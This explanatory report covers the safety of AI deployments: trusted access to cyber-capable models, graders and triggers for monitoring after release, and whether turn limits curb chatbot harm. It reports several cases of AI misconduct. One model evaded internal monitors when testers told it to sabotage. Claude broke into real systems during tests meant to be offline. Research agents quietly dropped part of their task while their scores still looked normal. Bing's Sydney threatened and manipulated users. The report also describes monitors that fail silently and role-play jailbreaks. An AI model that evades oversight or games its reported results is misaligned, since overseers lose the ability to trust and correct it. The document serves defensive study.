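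OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that even that wait frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it.

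A stage that lasts only days gives vetted users little time to find problems, so the decision to widen access must have rested mainly on pre-launch tests. In one of these, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs an automatic monitor whenever outside users have Astra operate tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

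Daybreak has two levels. Blue is for common defensive work, and Red is for approved organisations that do riskier work, such as building attacks to test their own defences. Before the launch, OpenAI said a small group of testers would get Astra for advanced security work first, followed by Blue users. In November 2026, Blue users still had the same safeguards on Astra as the general public, and only Red organisations could get fewer refusals. OpenAI applied the same rule to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released that month and also rated Critical.

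Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or pass it on to customers. Approval does not turn Daybreak on by itself, so an approved organisation must also enable it for particular staff or projects. This limits the damage if somebody else at the organisation wants to misuse the model.

### Objections to trusted access

One complaint is that defenders outside the programme are left exposed. In April 2026, Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution with access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had confirmed that JPMorgan had access, and four other large US banks reportedly did too. Payment Expert (2026) reported that OpenAI then offered GPT-5.5 to European banks. By June, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity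 agency had reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Companies can also let customers benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through a tool that scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because users can't ask for an attack. The tool suits organisations that mainly need repairs, but it doesn't help a security researcher who has to show that an attack would work.

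Money is another obstacle. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a Daybreak initiative that gives priority to groups such as local governments, community banks, and water and electricity providers. Even with funding, a small water company may have no staff who can act on a model's findings. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered US states and utilities technical assistance as well as credits.

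A harder objection to answer is that AI companies now decide which security firms have the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and points out that selective access also lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Soon after Glasswing began, OpenAI criticised "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" (quoted in Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*). But OpenAI also decides who gets access under its own programme, and one factor it considers is an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

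Open applications are fairer than invitations. Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access. But Anthropic still chooses among its own customers, partners and possible competitors. Free Systems proposes an independent body with its own board and funding, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually be best placed to do such work. An independent body would remove the conflict of interest, but it might slow access for defenders who need it urgently.

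Finally, restrictions on one company's model lose much of their value once others release similar models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If one of them publishes its model's weights, nobody can restrict access to that model. Trusted access can therefore only give defenders a head start, and its value depends on how quickly they fix flaws. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch, and organisations then have to install the patches. A hospital that installs patches once a year could be no safer when the head start ends.

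## What should be measured after release, and what should stop a rollout?

A company that has released a new version to some users needs to notice problems quickly and know how it will respond. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods, in 2025 and 2026, when it was slow to notice problems. Both times, users complained for weeks before the company found all the causes.

### What each kind of measurement can detect

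Servers record errors and response times for every request, so engineers can see a change within minutes. These figures show crashes and overload but not bad advice. Simple programs can also count some faults in the text, such as empty answers or characters from the wrong alphabet.

Ratings are closer than usage figures to what users think, but many people never rate anything, and those who do may reward flattery, as they did with GPT-4o. Usage figures cover every user but are hard to interpret. Conversations might get longer because the chatbot has become more useful, or because it now needs more attempts to get something right.

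Graders can check what the chatbot wrote in millions of conversations a day, but only for behaviours on a predefined list. Their mistakes matter a great deal when a behaviour is rare.

Complaints can reveal a problem that nobody listed, but they are scattered across feedback forms, support emails and social media.

Reports from outsiders, such as doctors, journalists and security researchers, can describe what happened after a conversation ended. They may arrive months late, but they sometimes expose problems that internal monitoring missed. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This access route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the same day.

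### Six faults in Claude

The table lists the faults Anthropic described in its two accounts. The first three came from the software that runs the models, and the last three from changes to Claude Code.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
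| Compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Likeliest next word sometimes dropped |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less capable answers |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Poorer code |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens, a feature not yet released. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers misrouted many more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

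These percentages understate how many people had trouble. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so one user could get several poor answers in a row while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

The compiler bug had been present for months. In December 2024, Anthropic found that servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

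Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and sends a change to a canary first. If these changes went through a canary, it did not reveal the faults. The routing error would have been easy to miss in a canary where only 0.8% of requests went wrong. The evaluations also missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

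Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first could not tell their complaints from the usual variation. It began investigating late in the month. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routing change.

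Anthropic also announced too early that the trouble was over. On 9 September it wrote in its public incident log that it had resolved two faults, and three days later it added that one of them also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release. In a comment quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn, an outside engineer, noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and complained that the company planned to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism fits the compiler bug best, since a test of that one step could compare its result with the correct one. It fits the routing error less well, because each server was working as engineers had configured it.

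Developers can also easily dismiss such complaints by checking the wrong thing. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who answered complaints about Claude 3 by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. That may have been a good answer in 2024, but the faults in 2025 were in the software around the model, so checking the model file would not have found them.

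### Claude Code, March–April 2026

In the first change that spring, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the tool sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to have frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium gave slightly less capable answers and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and after more complaints the company restored the old default.

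Complaints turned out to be a better guide than usage figures to whether people were happy with medium. Users could have switched and didn't, but few people change a default, so staying on medium was weak evidence that they liked it.

An ordinary bug discarded Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to reduce the cost of resuming. But the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Human and software reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug.

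Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code and the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

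The bug was probably visible in ordinary telemetry. Discarding the reasoning kept the service from reusing work it had stored from earlier requests, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of how often the service reused stored work, split by software version and by whether the session had been idle, might have shown the problem before anyone could explain the forgetful answers.

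Anthropic deleted lines of the system prompt one at a time, ran a wider set of evaluations on each version, and found that the instruction to keep replies short had caused damage.

Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact version the public gets. It has also promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. The last promise suggests that Anthropic had not always used soak periods and gradual rollouts for such changes.

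### What privacy costs an investigation

Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 this kept engineers from reading some of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. The limits are reasonable, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. But the limits also make the company depend on users who volunteer examples. In 2026 Anthropic credited such users with making its repairs possible.

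Privacy-preserving analysis avoids some of this by having a model read each conversation and write a short summary without names or other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and staff see a description of a group only if it includes enough different people. They might learn that 4,000 people asked about stopping antidepressants last week, without being able to open any of those conversations.

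Grouping and summarizing conversations is a good way to learn what people use a chatbot for, but it works poorly for tracking down a rare fault. If a group must include at least 100 people, a fault that has affected 30 will not appear. A summary also leaves out details an engineer needs. If one word in a conversation about tax came out in Thai, the summary would probably mention only tax.

A company can recover much of the lost information by storing technical details separately from the text. For each conversation, it can record the model version, the system prompt and the servers used, and attach these to any complaint. In August 2025, engineers with such records could have checked whether complaints were more common on one group of servers without reading any conversations. When engineers do need the text, they can ask the user for permission, or the company can let a few authorised staff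 open flagged conversations and record who opened each one and why.

Outside researchers can also study questions that take longer to answer, such as how people come to rely on chatbots. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### When almost every alarm is false

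Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of good ones (its specificity). If it reads a million conversations, 100 of which are bad, it flags 90 of the bad ones and 1% of the 999,900 good ones, which is 9,999.

The company now has 10,089 flags, and fewer than one in 100 is correct. At two minutes each, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read them.

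If a new release doubles the fault rate, the grader flags 180 bad conversations and 9,998 good ones, a total of 10,178, which is 89 more than before. A count of this size typically varies by about 100 in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the increase. To detect the doubling reliably from the number of flags, the company would need about 20 million conversations on each version, compared with 235,000 if the grader never made mistakes.

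The company has to remove the false positives, which it can do by sending the flagged conversations to a second grader. This grader can be slower and more expensive because it reads only 1% of the traffic. Making the first grader more sensitive would hardly help, since catching every bad conversation would add only ten correct flags to the original 90.

If the second grader is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it confirms the flags on 81 bad conversations and wrongly confirms those on about 100 good ones. When the fault rate doubles, the total number of confirmed flags rises from 181 to 262, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the second grader, about 530,000 conversations on each version are enough to detect the doubling.

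This result depends mostly on the assumption that the two graders' mistakes are unrelated. Two graders built on similar models might both mistake a novelist's dialogue for real advice. If the second grader wrongly confirms 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, the total rises only from 2,081 to 2,162, and the doubling again can't be distinguished from chance.

Anthropic uses two stages to monitor much of its own staff's work with Claude. The blogger Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. Researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. Losing real cases may be acceptable if the system discards them at random, because a repeated fault will still get through eventually, but it is much worse if the system always discards the same kind.

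Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a larger example. Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some tests that had also been online, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among those. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

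Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

People also need to check the graders. In the worked example, staff could read all 181 confirmed flags in about six hours and throw out the mistakes. Finding what the graders missed is much harder. The first grader misses ten bad conversations among the 990,000 it passes, so a person who reads 1,000 of those at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. Staff must therefore measure sensitivity on conversations they already know are bad, which may be easier to recognise than those in real use.

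A control group on the old version accounts for changes unrelated to the release, but it doesn't reduce the number of false flags. If a television drama prompts people to ask about antidepressants, flags will rise on both versions. The same version of the grader has to label both groups over the same period, because a grader update could change how often it wrongly flags good conversations.

### How to write a trigger

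A trigger needs a metric, a threshold, a time window, a named person with authority to act, and an action that follows if that person does nothing. For the chatbot with 100 million users, a trigger for encouraging people to stop their medicine might read:

At the 1% stage, the rollout pauses if, within 24 hours, the two graders confirm at least 50 more cases on the new version than in an equally large control group. The safety engineer on duty then has two hours to decide whether to resume. If the engineer doesn't decide in time, the pipeline returns the cohort to the old version.

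With a million conversations a day in each group and the better pair of graders above, two equally good versions would differ by 50 or more in that direction on about one day in 250. If the new version had doubled the fault rate, the trigger would go off on the first day about 93% of the time. A company that wanted to react within six hours would have a quarter of the data, so it would need a different threshold. If it checked every hour, it would also need a sequential test.

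The default action matters because people miss warnings, as Knight Capital's staff did with 97 emails. If the rollout continues when nobody responds, one unread message is enough to let a fault spread.

The person who decides whether to stop a rollout should not be the one whose launch is at stake. The company should also write down the conditions for stopping before it sees any results, because a bad result is easy to explain away once everyone is looking forward to the release.

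Some harms are so serious that a company may want to react to a single confirmed case. Pausing the rollout while someone reads the conversation makes sense then, but automatically returning to the old version may not, because the old version could have the same fault at the same rate.

### How many alarms, and who answers them

A company that watches many metrics will get false alarms even if each test is sound. Suppose it runs 20 independent checks on a harmless release, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

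1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but still much higher than the 25% for 20 looks at one metric.

Suppose the company makes 100 releases and ten have a real fault, which the relevant check detects 80% of the time. It can expect about 58 false alarms on the 90 good releases and nine alarms on the ten faulty ones, so only about one alarm in seven involves a faulty release.

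The company can instead give each check a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which lowers the chance of at least one across all 20 to 5%. It then gets about four false alarms and eight correct ones. To keep the 80% chance of detection, it needs almost twice as many conversations. It could also let only a few important metrics stop a rollout and use the others to work out what went wrong.

Software should act on its own when errors or response times get much worse, because these measurements are reliable and waiting for a person would only add delay. Changes in what the chatbot writes need more judgement, but it still makes sense to let software pause the rollout, since a pause leaves most users on a version the company already knows. A person can then read the flagged conversations and decide whether to resume or roll back. Rolling back can also do harm, for example if the new version had fixed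 a safety problem.

The change to Claude Code's default reasoning shortened waits but made answers worse. No automatic rule could have decided which mattered more, so a person had to. If a date for that decision had been set before the release, the change might not have lasted 34 days.

### Monitors that fail silently

A monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms, which looks the same as having no problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's monitoring as well as its models, and it discloses several failures of this kind.

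The largest involved the platforms where contractors test Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reports that the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and had 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations.

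Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people were trying to provoke bad answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere, and raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

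Other failures followed a similar pattern. Zvi quotes Anthropic's admission that it had set up its training data filters incorrectly and didn't notice for several generations of models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, describes a research project in which AI agents privately decided to stop doing part of their task. The automatic scores still looked normal, and a person discovered the decision three days later by reading the agents' shared notebook.

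The company can guard against a monitor failing unnoticed with fairly little effort. It can compare the number of conversations its graders labelled with the number the service handled, and pause the rollout if too many went unlabelled. It can also keep separate switches for blocking and recording, so that turning off one leaves the other on.

The company can also plant conversations it knows are bad, as the commentary recommends. If it plants 1,000 a day and its grader should catch 90%, fewer than 870 flags on them would be a strong sign that something had broken. The planted conversations have to arrive by every route that real ones take. At Anthropic, tests sent through the public chatbot could not have revealed the failure, because the setting had turned off the classifiers only on the contractors' platforms.

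## Do limits on conversation length prevent harm?

When a chatbot misbehaves mainly in long conversations, the company can shorten them without withdrawing the release. A turn limit caps the number of turns, each a user message and its reply, in one conversation or one day. Microsoft imposed the best-known limit on Bing Chat in February 2023, ten days after launch. The limit probably helped, but Microsoft made other changes around the same time, and later experiments have found faults that appear within the first few turns.

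### Bing Chat, 2020–2023

Bing Chat, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, ran on a model from OpenAI. Microsoft began testing a forerunner, codenamed Sydney, in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, user Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney "became rude". When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot.

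The complaint was a spontaneous report, and nobody at Microsoft seems to have recognised its importance. A customer service representative on the forum asked whether it was about Bing. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Microsoft's web services, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Parakhin later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases.

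On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened the new Bing to people on a waiting list. Its post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, says that people in more than 169 countries were testing the chatbot and had given 71% of its answers a thumbs-up. It also says that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone Microsoft had not intended.

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes the most famous example, a conversation that lasted two hours and 61 turns. At turn 16, after Roose asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self" and to be as unfiltered as possible, it wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. At turn 28 it asked him to leave it alone. At turn 44 it told him it loved him, and it later insisted that he was unhappily married.

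The column appeared on 16 February. The next day, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. Many users asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft began to relax the limits within days.

| 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| By 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
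| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft raised the limit in small steps and watched the results. Endicott's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* quotes Parakhin, who wrote in March that a limit of eight "seems to be holding up fine". By mid-March the limit was above 15, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble.

Microsoft had also changed the chatbot by then. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that the model sometimes confused its own answers with search results and users' questions, and that a new tagging system helped it tell them apart. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) quotes Parakhin saying that a new system prompt had to come before any further increase in turns. Mollman reports that when asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now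 replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

Microsoft's posts give no rate of hostile replies before or after any of these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the turn limit contributed. Microsoft could have found out by giving different limits to randomly chosen groups of users.

By September 2023 the limit had little to do with safety. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) quotes Parakhin saying it was mainly meant to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject.

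### How much harm can 1% of conversations hold?

When Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit, it said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If Microsoft counted messages from both sides, 50 messages is 25 turns, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations ran for six to 24 turns, which the limit would also cut short.

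It also doesn't show that the problem was small. Suppose 99 of every 100 conversations last three turns and the other lasts 25. The long conversation contains 25 of the 322 turns, or 8%. If every turn is equally risky, it also accounts for 8% of the harm. But if each turn after the fifteenth is 100 times as risky as an earlier one, it accounts for 77% of the harm.

In that second case, a limit of 15 turns would prevent 76% of all harm, and a limit of five would prevent only slightly more, 77%. Even if everyone who reached the five-turn limit immediately started a new conversation and used the same 25 turns, harm would still fall by 75%, because nobody would reach the risky turns.

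Whether limits on conversation length prevent harm depends on whether length causes it. Long conversations may instead be risky because of who has them, such as people who are lonely or in a crisis. If those people face the same high risk at every turn, a limit prevents no harm when they start a new conversation.

We can't tell which is true from the best records of such conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The median conversation had 14 messages and the average had 82, so the shorter half contained less than 9% of the messages.

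In the study, declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. But romantic messages also tended to come before long stretches of further conversation, so romance may have prolonged the conversations, rather than length leading to romance. The study had no comparison group of people who had long conversations without coming to harm.

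Some hostile replies also come after very little conversation. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published Bing's hidden instructions, later asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The search results prompted the hostility, so a turn limit would do little to prevent it.

Roose's transcript shows that the effect of a limit depends heavily on the number of turns allowed. A limit of five would have ended his conversation while the chatbot was still politely refusing to reveal its rules. Under the limit of 20 that Microsoft allowed a month later, he could have reached the discussion of its shadow self. Under the limit of 30, he could also have reached its request to be left alone, but not its declaration of love.

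### Why conversations go wrong

A language model usually has no record of its assigned role apart from the system prompt and the conversation so far, which it rereads for each reply. If the system prompt is 500 words and each turn is 200, the system prompt makes up 71% of the text after one turn and 5% after 50. One theory is that the conversation gradually outweighs the instructions. But developers train models to give the system prompt extra weight, so its share of the words is only a rough guide to its influence.

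A second theory is that the model continues whatever pattern the conversation has established. Microsoft suggested this in its first-week post, writing that the model at times tried to reflect the tone of the questions. The model could also pick up patterns from its own replies. In Roose's transcript, most replies from turn 44 onwards end with "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?"

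*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested how models move away from their usual assistant persona. It identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes this persona from other characters a model can play. Other AI models then acted as users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three openly available models. The three stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

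These models had no system prompt for the conversation to outweigh. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that what people write matters more than the number of turns. The two are hard to separate, though, because people rarely open a conversation with their most intimate message. Roose, for example, wrote "i trust you and i like you!" at turn 42, two turns before the declaration of love.

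A third explanation is that errors compound. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, give the example of Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting only in the last message, a model may already have answered "three hours". The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that tries to correct its first answer can do worse than one that starts again.

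### How much models decline over several turns

Laban and Hayashi gave models 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, with the instructions for each given either all at once or in pieces, one per turn. A cheaper model played the user. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time with full instructions and 46% when they came in pieces.

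Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the decline. The models mostly became less consistent rather than less capable. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

In a smaller test with two models, performance was unreliable when the researchers split the instructions across just two turns, and splitting them into as many as eight made little further difference. A limit of five turns would not prevent this kind of failure, and it could cause more such failures if people have to explain their task again and leave something out.

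More recent models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models, the drop shrank only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10–20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) found that letting models look up documents improved their answers but did not remove the decline. Published tests mostly cover models older than GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the companies knows how well the newest ones do.

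The decline also appears with questions from real patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their next ones. Part of that drop may be because follow-up questions can be harder. Laban and Hayashi avoided this problem by using the same task in both conditions.

Training can remove much of the decline. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that recovered 75–100% of the lost performance in small open models, though the smallest model got worse at answering single questions. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting a model's own earlier replies from its input also partly restored performance on maths problems, because those replies often interfered with later answers.

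In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 psychiatric patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. They looked for the first reply that crossed a professional boundary, most often by promising that everything would definitely be fine. That reply came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a fixed script, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness. A five-turn limit would have come too late in many of the adaptive conversations.

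These averages are weak evidence that length itself makes a model's safeguards less reliable. The scripts began with everyday worries and became more demanding over time, so the later breaches may reflect harder messages. A fairer test would also put the most demanding message at the start of some conversations.

### Reminders and safeguards since 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safety rules.

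OpenAI responded that month by introducing reminders to take a break during long sessions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*. It did not set a turn limit. The reminders are only a slight inconvenience to users, but users can dismiss them, and those most absorbed in a conversation are probably the most likely to. These OpenAI announcements contain no evidence that the reminders change what people do.

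In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. This may help in a crisis, but it does not fix the decline over several turns, since the two reasoning models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment declined about as much as the others.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further step from May 2026, in which a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can consult these notes in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others.

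OpenAI doesn't give the scores behind these percentages. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had earlier claimed an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the May tests must have been harder or have measured something else. Progress is also uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's simulated long conversations about self-harm.

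Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, announced a stricter limit, an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. This protects minors from harms that start in the first few turns as well as from later ones, but it works only if the company knows which users are minors, and it doesn't protect vulnerable adults.

Some chatbots can end a conversation themselves, as Bing did in 2023 when people asked about its feelings. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models a similar ability for persistently abusive conversations and instructed them not to use it when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. Ending conversations because of their content lets most long conversations continue, but it relies on the judgement of the same model that may have gone wrong.

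### What a limit costs

Length limits most obviously hurt people with long tasks. Some Bing users asked for 40 or 50 turns to work on research papers. Programming assistants often need many more, and a low limit would make them nearly useless. Microsoft reduced the annoyance by adding a counter that showed people how close they were to the limit. It said this would help because it was hard to anticipate when a conversation would have to end.

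A sudden ending could be dangerous for someone in distress. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tested three mental health chatbots that had passed tests with direct statements about suicide. All three failed when a simulated user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. People who reveal such thoughts slowly may reach a five-turn limit just as their meaning becomes clear, and the next conversation would begin without the earlier hints. A company that uses a limit should at least exempt these conversations, or end them by connecting the person to human help.

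People can also get around a limit by continuing in a new conversation. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. A daily limit makes this harder. Microsoft's first daily limit, 50 turns, would have stopped Roose before turn 61 even if he had kept starting new conversations. By 8 March the daily limit was 120 turns, enough for almost two conversations of that length.

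Memory weakens turn limits even when nobody is trying to get around them. In 2023 Microsoft cleared the context at the end of each conversation, so the next one started afresh. With a chatbot that has memory, a new conversation may begin with a record of the beliefs or the relationship that the last one encouraged. OpenAI's safety notes use the same kind of mechanism to preserve warnings. A company that relies on restarts therefore has to decide which notes to carry over.

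### Closer checks as a conversation gets longer

A company can let long conversations continue and check them more carefully. In the example with 322 turns, ten come after the fifteenth, and they account for 76% of the harm if each is 100 times as risky as an earlier turn. A slow, expensive grader could check those ten replies before users see them, which would add about 3% to the number of turns the company has to check. If the grader caught 90% of the harmful ones, it would prevent 69% of all harm, compared with 76% for a limit of 15 turns. Users would lose useful conversations only through the grader's false alarms.

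The grader would need to read the whole conversation, because the failures in *TherapyProbe* depended on hints spread over several turns. It should also start earlier when the subject is risky, because the drift in *The Assistant Axis* depended heavily on subject. For example, turn 6 of a conversation about loneliness may need closer attention than turn 60 of one about a spreadsheet.

When a check finds a problem, the company can take a milder step than ending the conversation, such as repeating the system prompt, handing the conversation to another model, or starting a new context with a summary of what the user wants. Laban and Hayashi found that restating all the user's earlier messages at the end raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 77, but it scored 93 when given full instructions at the start. *The Assistant Axis* reports that keeping a model's internal activity from moving too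 far from the assistant persona cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on a test that used role-play to get past safeguards, without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability.

These measures take longer to build and test than a fixed limit. In February 2023, a Microsoft chatbot was threatening people. A five-turn limit was a reasonable emergency measure because Microsoft could apply it to everyone at once, even though it had no proven explanation for the threats, and relax it later.

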